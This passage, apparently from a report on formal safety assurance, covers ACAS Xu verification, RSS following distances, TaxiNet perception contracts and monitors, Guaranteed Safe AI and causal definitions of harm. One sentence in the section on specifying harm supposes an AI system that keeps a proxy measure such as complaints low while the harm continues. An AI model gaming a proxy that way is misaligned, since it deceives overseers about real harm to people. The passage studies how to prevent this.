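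Regulators have also begun to replace pilots' judgment with set distances between crewed aircraft. In January 2025 a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided in midair. AIN's *FAA Mandates Radar for Separation between Airplanes and Helicopters* (2026) reports that controllers in busy airspace may no longer rely on pilots to keep airplanes and helicopters apart by sight, and must instead use radar to maintain set distances.

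### ACAS Xu: from costs to advice

While RTCA was settling the numbers that define "well clear", the Air Line Pilots Association complained that the committee was neglecting what a drone should do once separation had failed. ACAS Xu addresses that problem. It is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, a family of systems the FAA developed to succeed TCAS. It gives one of five horizontal advisories: "clear of conflict" (do nothing), a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees per second.

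TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote. For ACAS X, engineers wrote down what they wanted to avoid and how much, and a computer worked out the advice. They gave a near mid-air collision a very high cost and gave small costs to alerts, stronger turns and reversals. They also wrote a model of how aircraft are likely to move in the next second, with probabilities. The computer then works backward from the moment of closest approach and fills in a table with this rule:

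*cost of a piece of advice = its immediate cost + the average, over everything that may happen next, of the lowest cost available then*

In flight, the system looks up the current situation and gives the advice with the lowest cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a near mid-air collision has a cost of 1 and an alert has a cost of 0.01. The system then stays silent unless a turn would lower the chance of a near mid-air collision by more than one percentage point. Doubling the cost of an alert doubles that threshold. The F-16 engineers made a similar trade-off when they set 1.5 seconds as the limit for a nuisance, but they could ask pilots directly. Here the trade-off is spread across a table that nobody can read through, so engineers have to run simulations, check the resulting alerts and near-collisions, and adjust the costs. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response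 Delay* (2025), which compares a different controller with ACAS Xu, also measures losses of well clear and near mid-air collisions, and adds the extra distance flown.

The table for ACAS Xu took up more than two gigabytes, too much for many certified flight computers. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate it, which reduced the storage to under three megabytes. They trained 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and five values of the previous advice. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds, and returns a score for each of the five possible pieces of advice, of which the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

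### The ten properties that Reluplex checked

A network that imitates a table well on average may still be badly wrong between the tested points. *Reluplex* (2017) presented a tool for ruling out such errors and used the prototype ACAS Xu networks as its case study. Each network has 300 units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any fixed choice of which units pass on their input, the network is ordinary linear arithmetic, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex first solves the linear part without the ReLU rule, using the simplex algorithm (unrelated to the Simplex architecture for run-time assurance). It then repairs the units that violate the rule, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs don't work.

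The user gives the tool a property, and the tool searches for an input that violates it. If the search ends without finding one, the property holds for every input. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a companion paper, explains that a property must be written as linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Properties are therefore stated in terms of distances, angles, speeds and scores.

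Two of the ten properties for ACAS Xu, in plain words, are:

- If the intruder is directly ahead and coming toward the drone, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.
- If the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network advises either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again.

Reluplex proved that the head-on property held for all 42 networks tested. For the "weak left" property, it found an input for which the network gave different advice. It found counterexamples to two of the ten properties and ran out of time on some of the remaining checks.

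The researchers who built the tool wrote the properties. Two of them, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had also worked on compressing the tables into networks. The properties therefore reflect what people who knew the system well expected of sensible advice. The researchers did not claim that the list covers every situation that matters, and they did not derive it through aviation's separate process for turning hazards into requirements.

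Even if all ten properties had held, drones could still collide, and the head-on property illustrates why. Its formal version covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The aircraft are then closing at 1,940 feet per second at least, so they meet in less than a second:

*1,800 ÷ 1,940 = 0.93 second*

A strong turn at 3 degrees per second moves the drone about 22 feet sideways in that time. A near mid-air collision includes any approach within 500 feet horizontally if the aircraft are at the same altitude, so in that case no advice available to the network can prevent one. The theorem is correct and rules out a network that fails to react, but it does not establish that the reaction comes early enough.

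The other nine properties have the same limitation, because each concerns one answer to one situation. Whether aircraft collide depends on a series of answers, and on how quickly the drone turns, how the intruder responds and how accurate the sensors are. The network's inputs and outputs contain none of this. To prove that aircraft stay apart, engineers have to combine the network with a model of flight. They start from every state in which an encounter could begin, work out what the network may advise and where the aircraft could be a moment later, and repeat until the aircraft have passed. Julian and Kochenderfer did this in 2019 for networks inspired by ACAS X. They proved some of them safe for limited aircraft movements, and found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed the limits. The result is the kind of safety envelope the F-16's designers needed, and it depends on assumptions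 about how the other pilot flies.

Reluplex needed hours to check some of these properties. Leading tools at the annual competition for neural-network verifiers now settle most of them in seconds and also work on networks with millions of parameters. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still builds on Reluplex, applying it to convolutional networks, which are widely used to process images. But the faster tools check the same ten properties, and the 2017 list remains a standard test for new tools partly because such lists are scarce.

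### A safe following distance for cars

The road-traffic counterpart of "well clear" is in the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires a driver to keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to avoid a collision if it suddenly slows or stops. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, turned this duty into a formula. Their set of formulas, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), also covers sideways distance, cutting in, right of way and places where the view is blocked.

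For two cars in the same lane, RSS imagines the worst case that it considers reasonable. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind needs a moment to respond, and during that moment it may even be accelerating. It then brakes at a moderate rate that it can be relied on to reach. The gap is safe if the cars still do not touch:

*safe gap = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² ÷ (2 × b) − w² ÷ (2 × B)*

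Here v is the speed of the car behind, w the speed of the car in front, t the response time, a the maximum acceleration of the car behind during that time, b its minimum braking afterward, and B the maximum braking of the car in front. The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers while responding, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front. If the result is negative, any gap is safe.

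Suppose both cars travel at 20 meters per second (72 kilometers per hour). The response time is 1 second, the car behind may accelerate at 3 meters per second squared, it brakes at 4, and the car in front brakes at 8. Then:

*20 + 1.5 + 23² ÷ 8 − 20² ÷ 16 = 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 meters*

Every number except the speeds is an assumption or a commitment that someone has to choose, and the gap is sensitive to most of them:

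| Change to the example | Safe gap |
| --- | --- |
| None | 62.6 m |
| The car in front can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 67.6 m |
| The response time is 0.5 second instead of 1 | 43.2 m |
| The car behind commits to braking at 8 m/s² instead of 4 | 29.6 m |

If the designers assume the car in front will brake at 8 meters per second squared and it brakes at 10, a car following at exactly 62.6 meters can be 5 meters too close to stop in time. In the worst case it hits the stopped car at 6.3 meters per second, about 23 kilometers per hour, even though its software met its specification throughout.

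Designers could avoid this by assuming the hardest braking that any car can manage, but larger gaps cause other problems. Drivers commonly learn to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which is 40 meters at this speed. With cars 5 meters long, one lane carries about 1,600 cars an hour at that spacing and fewer than 1,100 at 62.6 meters. Other drivers would also keep moving into the space, and the RSS car would have to fall back each time. Committing the RSS car to harder braking shortens the gap, but it then has to brake that hard whenever the rule requires it, which is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous if the driver behind is too close. The car may also be unable to brake that hard on a wet or icy road.

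The RSS paper argues that a car that follows the rules will never cause a collision, and that there would be no collisions if everyone followed them. A car that complies with RSS can still be hit, for example by a truck from behind while it waits at a red light. Limiting the guarantee to collisions the car causes makes a proof possible, since no car can control what others do, and it resembles the way courts and insurers assign fault. Passengers may want more protection than that, and RSS also requires a car to avoid a collision that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another.

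The Mobileye researchers left regulators to set the parameter values. The standard that followed, IEEE 2846 (2022), lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model for automated driving has to include, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake and how long a driver takes to respond. It calls for "reasonably foreseeable" assumptions but does not fix their values. Manufacturers can therefore use different values and still follow the standard, as long as they can defend their choices.

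Traffic recordings can help by showing how often drivers brake harder than 8 meters per second squared, but someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable. The well-clear panel faced the same decision and wrote down a limit that others could dispute, which was that no more than 5 percent of violations would end in a near mid-air collision. IEEE 2846 sets no such limit for cars.

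## A neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway

The ACAS Xu networks received five numbers, each with a physical meaning, so researchers could state properties about distances and angles. Boeing's experimental network TaxiNet instead uses camera images to help an aircraft follow the centerline of a runway or taxiway. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program used it as a test case for learning-enabled components. Nobody has a formal specification of the correct output for every image, so each group that has tried to prove the aircraft safe has had to assume something about the camera and the network.

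### Evidence that depends on conditions

DARPA defines the program's goal, "continual assurance", as a provisional assurance of safety that engineers give at design time, then monitor, update and evaluate while the system operates. Earlier methods assume that a system stops learning once it enters service. Testing alone would take too long. In a 2017 briefing, DARPA cited a RAND report for estimates that it would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

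The briefing introduces the idea of "conditional evidence". Engineers finish the tests and proofs for an ordinary system before anyone uses it, but for a learning-enabled system, those tests and proofs are valid only under certain conditions, which monitors must check during operation. For example, engineers might prove that an aircraft stays on the runway as long as the network's error is below one meter. They then also need an onboard monitor to check that the error stays below that limit.

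DARPA's illustrative targets for the last phase were safety arguments with 1,000 pieces of conditional evidence, monitors that use no more than 10 percent of the system's resources, and a thousandth of the usual number of physical trials. Galois' *Assured Learning*, which describes one of the program's projects, says that when an assumption made at design time fails, the software will reassess the level of assurance and either tell the user or change its behavior. In HACMS, by contrast, people judged the assumptions before the flight, and the vehicle did not recheck most of them.

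### The aircraft and its requirement

The camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. From each image, the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centerline (the offset) and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller turns the two estimates into a steering command. *SAVER* (2024), a study of a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 meters per second, gives one version of the rule:

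*steering angle = −0.74 × offset − 0.44 × heading error*

The offset is in meters and the angles are in degrees. If the network estimates that the aircraft is 5 meters right of the line and points 10 degrees to the right, the controller steers 8.1 degrees to the left.

The requirement is easy to write, but the studies use different numbers. Boeing's main requirement was to keep the aircraft within 1.5 meters of the centerline. Other studies use limits of 8 meters and 35 degrees, which the industry partner based on the taxiway's size and the difficulty of maneuvering from a sharper angle.

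A specification for the network is much harder to write. Its input is a color image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and the same aircraft position can produce countless images, depending on the light, the weather and the state of the pavement. Cai, Fan and Bak give an example involving a car's camera in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*. A specification might require the right answer for "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead", but nobody can define that set of images mathematically. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) also reports that there is no established method for modeling the range of real-world images.

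Neural networks also pose a problem for certification. DO-178C requires evidence that software does what its requirements prescribe and nothing else, but Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, notes that nothing in a network's code can be traced to a requirement.

### What went wrong in simulation

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for conditions in which TaxiNet fails. They used the X-Plane flight simulator and varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they did not know where the gaps were. Because some runs began up to 8 meters from the line, they weakened the requirement to:

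*within 10 seconds the aircraft is within 1.5 meters of the centerline, and it stays there until the run ends*

In more than 4,000 random runs of 30 seconds each, the aircraft met this requirement 55.2 percent of the time and left the runway entirely 9.1 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so the controller was not at fault.

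The researchers traced many of the network's errors to three causes. It did badly in dim early-morning light and failed at an intersection about 1,450 meters along the runway, where another runway obscures the markings. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated as the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image, and the fluctuations disappeared when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator.

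Retraining on more varied images helped. The best version met the requirement in 86 percent of runs and left the runway in 0.5 percent. Fremont and colleagues say this is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype not intended for deployment.

Each cause suggests an environmental assumption, such as "no strong shadow in view". But the search could reveal only problems related to the few parameters the researchers varied, which did not include snow or fresh paint.

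### Working backward from the requirement

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) observe in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* that a "lane" is hard to define in pixels, but the safety requirement of a lane-keeping system is fairly obvious. Engineers can therefore start from the requirement and calculate how much error the network can make without violating it.

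An invented, much simplified aircraft shows how. Let p be its true offset in meters, positive to the right, and y the network's estimate of p. Once a second, the controller moves the aircraft sideways by half the estimated offset, toward where it believes the line is:

*new p = p − y ÷ 2*

The position p must stay between −1.5 and 1.5. Suppose the estimate is always within 1.5 meters of the true position. An aircraft at 1.5 receives an estimate between 0 and 3, and its next position is between 0 and 1.5. The same check works for every other starting point in the range, so the aircraft never leaves it.

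That limit on the error is a perception contract. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define one as a map M that assigns to each true state x a set of permitted estimates M(x). Two conditions must hold, where R is the set of states in which the system has to stay:

- **Conformance.** For every state x in R, and every environment under consideration, the real network's estimate is in M(x).
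- **Correctness.** For every state x in R, and every estimate in M(x), the controller's response leads to another state in R.

Engineers can prove correctness because it concerns only the controller and the aircraft's motion. To assess conformance, which depends on the network and the world, Hsieh and colleagues set the center of each set of permitted estimates from data and its size from the safety requirement, then measured how often the real network's estimates fell inside. In some conditions more than 90 percent did, while in others the match was much poorer.

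Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the rule that combines the two halves. Call the controller and aircraft C, the camera and network N, the assumption A and the safety property P:

*If C guarantees P whenever A holds, and N always guarantees A, then C and N together guarantee P.*

They also have a computer find A, in four steps:

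1. Check that the aircraft is safe with perfect estimates.
2. Let the estimates take any value at all, however wrong.
3. Work backward from the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far, and mark the estimates that lead there.
4. Forbid those estimates and allow everything else.

The result is the weakest assumption. Any network that satisfies it keeps the aircraft safe, and any network that violates it does not. For the simplified aircraft, the weakest assumption is that y lies between 2p − 3 and 2p + 3, which is more generous than a fixed error limit:

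| True offset | Estimates within 1.5 m of the truth | All estimates that keep the aircraft in range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 m right | 0 to 3 | 0 to 6 |
| On the line | −1.5 to 1.5 | −3 to 3 |
| 1.5 m left | −3 to 0 | −6 to 0 |

At the right edge, a large overestimate is harmless because it only sends the aircraft farther back across the line.

Păsăreanu and colleagues computed an assumption for a model of the taxiing system that divides offsets and headings into intervals. With three intervals for each, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states and the assumption had seven. With 101 intervals for the offset, the assumption had 301 states, and a laptop computed it in about 82 seconds.

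The assumption can also yield rules for single images. One rule covers an aircraft that is well to the right and heading right. The network may correctly output both the offset and the heading, only the offset, or only the heading, because the controller turns left in all three cases. The project's industry partner was using such rules to help write requirements for the network. These requirements come from the taxiway's dimensions, the controller and the aircraft's motion, and nobody had to describe an image to get them.

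The rule for combining the halves also has a second premise, that the camera and network always guarantee A. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove this formally, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely.

### A shadow that moves with the aircraft

Suppose the simplified aircraft is exactly on the centerline on a clear afternoon. The edge of its shadow lies 4 meters to the right, and the network mistakes the edge for the centerline. It estimates that the aircraft is 4 meters left of the line (y = −4), so the controller moves the aircraft 2 meters to the right.

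That already violates the 1.5-meter requirement. The aircraft's shadow moves with it, so the next estimate is also −4. The offset grows to 4, 6 and 8 meters, and in the fifth second the aircraft passes the 8-meter limit and leaves the taxiway.

A skid mark in the same place would have a different effect, because it stays where it is. After the first move, the mark is only 2 meters away, so the aircraft moves 1 meter, then half a meter, and settles on the mark. It stays on the taxiway but remains 4 meters from the centerline. (For the real TaxiNet, Fremont and colleagues found that adding a tire mark to the image had a negligible effect.)

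The proof is still correct in both cases, as it is for the drone that crosses its fence because of a false satellite signal. An estimate of −4 when the aircraft is on the centerline violates the contract, so the theorem guarantees nothing about where the aircraft goes.

### An image generator in place of the world

Another approach replaces the camera and its surroundings with a neural network that generates images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applied it to the taxiing system. The generator takes the aircraft's offset and heading, plus a few numbers representing variation in the scene, and produces a runway image. Researchers can then combine the generator, TaxiNet and the controller into a single function from position to steering command, which existing tools can analyze.

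Cai and colleagues describe the procedure and make it more precise. They divide the offsets and headings into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. For each cell, a tool computes every steering command that any generated image could cause, and from those, every cell the aircraft could reach next. The researchers repeat this until no new cells appear. An aircraft that starts anywhere within 10 meters of the line and 10 degrees of its direction provably converges toward the center. The earlier method narrowed its final position to 661 cells, and the improved one to 240.

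They also analyzed an emergency braking system. When the controller acted 20 times a second, they could not determine the safety of 38.7 percent of the cells. At five times a second, that share fell to 3.5 percent because errors in the analysis accumulated over fewer steps. In simulations, however, the slower controller had 4.4 percent more unsafe cells, even though its proof was more complete.

The generator replaces the impossible specification with a possible one, which covers "all images that can be produced by" a particular network. Cai and colleagues state that meeting this specification does not guarantee real-world safety. In their taxiing study, two numbers represent all variation in the scene. If the training images contain no afternoon shadow, the generator probably cannot produce one, so the proof will not cover it.

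Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, state the missing link as an explicit assumption:

*for every position and every real scene, the generator can produce an image that differs from the camera's by at most ε*

If this holds, every position the real aircraft can reach is among those the analysis computes. To save computing time, the researchers verify only a random sample of starting positions. If they sample N positions and prove V of them safe, then with confidence 1 − δ:

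*share of safe starting positions ≥ V ÷ N − √(ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ 2N)*

If all 1,000 sampled starting positions are proved safe, the formula gives 99 percent confidence that at least 94.9 percent of all starting positions are safe. It accounts only for the choice of starting positions, so more samples would not help if the camera captured something that the generator cannot produce. The researchers trained their taxiing generator on 20,000 simulated images. They can test the assumption about ε on images but cannot prove it.

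### Error rates in place of the camera and network

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used a probabilistic analysis that needs no generator. They replaced the camera and network with a table of how often TaxiNet gives each answer for each true position, measuring the rates on 11,108 images from their industry partner. TaxiNet placed the aircraft's offset in the correct one of five intervals 62 percent of the time and its heading in the correct one of three 70 percent of the time. A model checker then computed the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far within a given number of steps.

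The team also added a check on the network's internal values that predicts when an answer is likely to be wrong. Of the images, 82.1 percent passed, and accuracy on these rose to 66 percent for the offset and 76 percent for the heading. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it gives up after a set number of failures in a row. With a limit of ten, the probability of giving up in the model is about 0.179¹⁰, or three in 100 million, for any one attempt to get an image that passes.

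That figure treats each image as an independent draw, but a shadow or a patch of fog would probably spoil ten images in a row as easily as one. The model also treats the network's errors as independent. Random errors partly cancel out, but the shadow in the worked example pushed the aircraft in the same direction every second. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that the table assumes the images are representative and conditions do not change over time, and call relaxing these assumptions an important task.

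### Checking the assumptions during taxiing

If nobody can prove that the network satisfies the contract, the aircraft can try to detect a violation. This is difficult because the contract compares the network's estimate with the true position, and the aircraft has the network because it doesn't know its true position.

Păsăreanu and colleagues handle this by deriving a stricter assumption that mentions only the estimates. The model's starting position is known, each estimate determines a command, and each command determines the next position in the model, so the monitor can calculate the aircraft's position from the estimates alone. In the shadow example, it would calculate that an estimate of −4 on the centerline would move the aircraft to 2 meters, and would stop the aircraft before it got there. But the model does not include crosswinds, so if one pushed the aircraft sideways, the monitor's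 calculated position would be wrong.

Such a monitor also interrupts often. Using the measured error rates, the team calculated that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the trip gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The Auto GCAS engineers faced the same conflict between protection and nuisance interruptions.

Collins Aerospace used other instruments instead. Cofer describes its demonstration on Boeing's taxiing system, a form of run-time assurance with four monitors:

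- **Satellite navigation** estimates the offset from the aircraft's measured velocity and is the preferred source.
- **Conventional computer vision** looks for the centerline by detecting edges and patterns. It takes over if the satellite signal is missing or less accurate.
- **Inertial sensors** estimate the offset from measured acceleration if the other two are unavailable.
- **A confidence monitor** judges whether the current image resembles the training data, which helps the system decide when to resume after an intervention.

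A contingency manager then orders the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Halting is not always safe, since an aircraft stopped on a runway is a hazard. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. The team generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, along with proofs, and used AGREE to check the contracts between components.

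To test the design, the team deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

The safety argument now depends on satellite navigation, edge detection and braking instead of the network. Engineers understand the errors of these much better. Still, a strong shadow might confuse the vision monitor as well as the network, and HACMS's requirements did not protect against false satellite signals either. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors that are simpler to verify than the network. They can for a centerline, because several instruments measure the same offset. It would be harder for a network that has to recognize a person on the taxiway, since no simple second instrument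 does that.

### Results on air, land and sea

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports on the program's first phase, which had test platforms in three domains.

| Platform | Task | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing's simulator and a small test aircraft | Follow the centerline and avoid obstacles while taxiing | Routed around an obstacle; stopped when the camera image was noisy or obscured |
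| Polaris MRZR, an Army off-road vehicle | Follow a planned path around obstacles | A learned classifier, proved to meet certain mathematical properties, separated ground from obstacles in laser-scanner data |
| Northrop Grumman's undersea vehicle | Inspect seafloor infrastructure without a map | Completed the mission safely from basic guidance, with much less time and energy |

On the land vehicle, HRL Laboratories combined computer-checked safety proofs about a mathematical model with a monitor that measures how far the vehicle departs from that model. This is a fairly pure example of conditional evidence. The article gives no failure rates for any of the three, so it is hard to compare them or tell how often the monitors missed something.

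Sandeep Neema, the program's manager, said that important work remained before real-world deployment, including better coverage of hazards and more robustness to changes in the environment. DARPA's later summary, *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, lists a public toolbox, a research community and a competition for neural-network verifiers among the results, but says "challenges remain for use in safety critical systems". The program produced methods and demonstrations but did not establish a way to certify a learning-enabled component.

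Its second phase included collision avoidance, which required a drone to stay "well clear" of other aircraft. According to Cofer (2023), researchers analyzed Boeing's network for this task with a verification tool and found that the drone did not turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance. This behavior was unintended, and the researchers could detect it because they could write the property as numbers.

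Boeing has since worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on automated taxiing. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports demonstrations with a Cessna Caravan intended to help establish the regulatory requirements for safety-related AI. In the system Boeing describes, a pilot oversees the steering, thrust and brakes.

### Perception contracts in 2025 and 2026

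In recent work, Miao and colleagues try to make contracts useful during operation by reversing them, so that a contract takes an estimate and returns every true state that could have produced it. If a car's camera estimates that the vehicle ahead is 20 meters away, and the contract allows an error of 3 meters, the true distance could be anywhere from 17 to 23 meters. The controller therefore acts as if it were 17.

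Miao and colleagues tested this on simulated cars that follow a lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead in various kinds of weather. The correction kept the cars safe in 33 of 45 scenarios where the original system had become unsafe. The cars took 2.8 percent longer on average in the corrected scenarios, so the method does not work simply by making them drive very slowly. They suggest that the other 12 scenarios failed because the reversed contract, which they had learned from data, did not always contain the true state. The controller then prepared for the worst case among a set of states that did not include the actual state.

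*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies a related idea to taxiing. Conformal prediction replaces a network's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, and a shield then restricts the aircraft's actions. The rate holds only if the calibration images resemble those seen in operation, and a new kind of shadow would break that assumption. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) also uses TaxiNet and divides the verification into scenarios.

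*CUBICS* (2026) writes a separate contract for each situation a learned component may meet. The contract's assumptions express how probable the situation is, and its guarantees rest on design analyses, field data and expert judgment. In principle, a camera component's guarantee could serve as evidence for the steering component's assumptions, as in the composition rule. The study evaluates only individual components and leaves contracts that span several of them to future work.

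## Specifying harm to people in a world model

The researchers who studied TaxiNet could state in meters where the aircraft had to stay, even though they could not define every possible camera image. Guaranteed Safe AI applies the same kind of reasoning to AI systems that advise people, design drugs or run infrastructure, where the requirement is that nobody comes to harm. Harm has no unit and no agreed boundary, so somebody has to define it before a proof can begin.

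Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose surrounding an AI system with three components:

- **World model.** A mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next.
- **Safety specification.** A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, written in the vocabulary of the world model.
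- **Verifier.** A program that works out how well the AI system meets the specification in the world model, and produces evidence that others can check.

The AI's outputs reach the world only after the verifier approves them. As with run-time assurance, the AI system itself can therefore remain a black box. In its simplest form, the guarantee is:

*in every world that the model allows, P(the AI system violates the specification) ≤ p*

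Dalrymple and colleagues want society to choose the acceptable risk p, ideally by collective deliberation. When p is zero, the guarantee is an ordinary proof. They also accept a weaker guarantee, an estimate of the risk that becomes more accurate with more computation.

Suppose a hypothetical AI system proposes doses of a blood-pressure drug, and the specification requires the chance of a dangerous drop in pressure to stay below 5 in 10,000. For one patient, the model's distributions put the chance between 1 and 3 in 10,000, so the verifier approves the dose. For another, greater uncertainty widens the range to 1 to 8 in 10,000, so the verifier rejects the dose, even though the true chance may be 1 in 10,000. If a third patient takes a second drug that the model leaves out, the verifier may approve a dangerous dose.

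Errors in the model add up over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof of perfect safety over n steps shows only that the real system stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, that bound is about 90 percent over 1,000 steps and 37 percent over 10,000.

### A scale of specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7, according to how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to write it. The examples in their table are invented and concern a household robot.

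| Level | Specification | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | The robot has no safety rule |
| 1 | Human judges rely on their intuitions | People watch the robot and decide whether it seems safe |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | "Don't hurt anyone", with another AI deciding what that covers |
| 3 | Hand-written rules for limited properties | The arm never pushes with more than 50 newtons |
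| 4 | Logic that relies on neural networks for some concepts | The arm never pushes *a person* with more than 50 newtons, and a network recognizes people |
| 5 | Many parts that AI writes and people audit | Hundreds of such rules, each with a human reviewer |
| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A formal definition of injury that covers falls, burns, poisoning and everything else |
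| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | No example exists |

The drone's fence, seL4's isolation theorem and the F-16's recovery rule are at Level 3. A general rule against harming people would be at Level 6.

Specifications on the scale can come from several sources. Engineers already write them by hand for controllers, and Dalrymple and colleagues consider doing so for larger properties challenging but perhaps feasible.

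A computer could also learn a specification from people's choices, usually in the form of a reward function, which scores outcomes. But different reward functions can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data. Someone who always orders tea may love tea, dislike coffee or believe the coffee there is bad. The learned function also depends heavily on assumptions about how people choose, and people usually cannot read it to check it.

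AI systems could draft specifications, criticize them, and find cases that one candidate specification accepts and another rejects. The last use seems most valuable for validation, because people can often judge a single case even if they cannot judge a page of logic.

Another option is a deliberately strict rule, such as requiring that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. Such a rule would be enough for safety but would exclude much useful work.

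Harm is difficult to specify from any of these sources. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on remote facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers could instead measure something that usually accompanies harm, such as complaints or hospital visits. But an AI system that optimizes to keep such a measure low may find ways to do so while the harm continues.

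Another option is to forbid only advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful. This would require a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs, and it would permit harm that the chatbot does not foresee. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives formal definitions of harm relative to an AI system's internal model.

### Two definitions, and a treatment that kills

Philosophers have long disagreed about what harm is. Ben Bradley called the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing it. Two groups of computer scientists have nevertheless defined it with causal models, sets of equations that describe how each variable depends on others. A computer can use such a model to calculate what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

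Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted account in philosophy, under which an action harms someone who would have been better off without it. They compare the action with a chosen default action:

*harm = the average amount by which the person would have been better off under the default action, counting cases where the person would have been worse off as zero*

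Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. With no treatment as the default action, and assuming that the effects of the treatments and the disease are independent, the results are:

| Out of 100 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
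| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Die | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 0 | 30 | 40 |

The survival rates are equal, so a system that compares only outcomes cannot choose between the treatments. Doctors prefer Treatment 1, and the definition supports that choice because Treatment 1 harms nobody while Treatment 2 harms 10 patients in 100.

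Richens and colleagues then subtract a penalty for harm from the expected benefit:

*score = expected utility − λ × expected harm*

λ is the weight given to harm beyond the lost benefit. Survival counts as 1 and death as 0. If Treatment 2 improved to cure 85 percent of patients and kill 15 percent, its harm would be 0.075. With λ at 1, it would score 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, still below Treatment 1's 0.8. Richens and colleagues applied the method to a statistical model of an antipsychotic drug and found that a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90 percent while losing only 2 percent of the drug's effect.

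A clinical trial cannot confirm the figure of 10 harmed patients. It could show that half of the patients survive untreated and 80 percent survive with Treatment 2. Those results would also fit a drug that kills only people who would have died anyway, which harms nobody, or one that kills only people who would have lived, which harms 20 in 100. No patient can both take the drug and go without it, so the number depends on the causal model. Richens and colleagues can calculate an upper limit on the harm when the model is unknown, but a specification that uses exact harm depends on an assumption that outcome statistics alone cannot validate.

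Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm differently. Halpern is also a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which offers a simplified version of this definition as a starting point. An action harms a person if:

- the outcome is worse for the person than a default level of well-being, and
- taking this action, instead of some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

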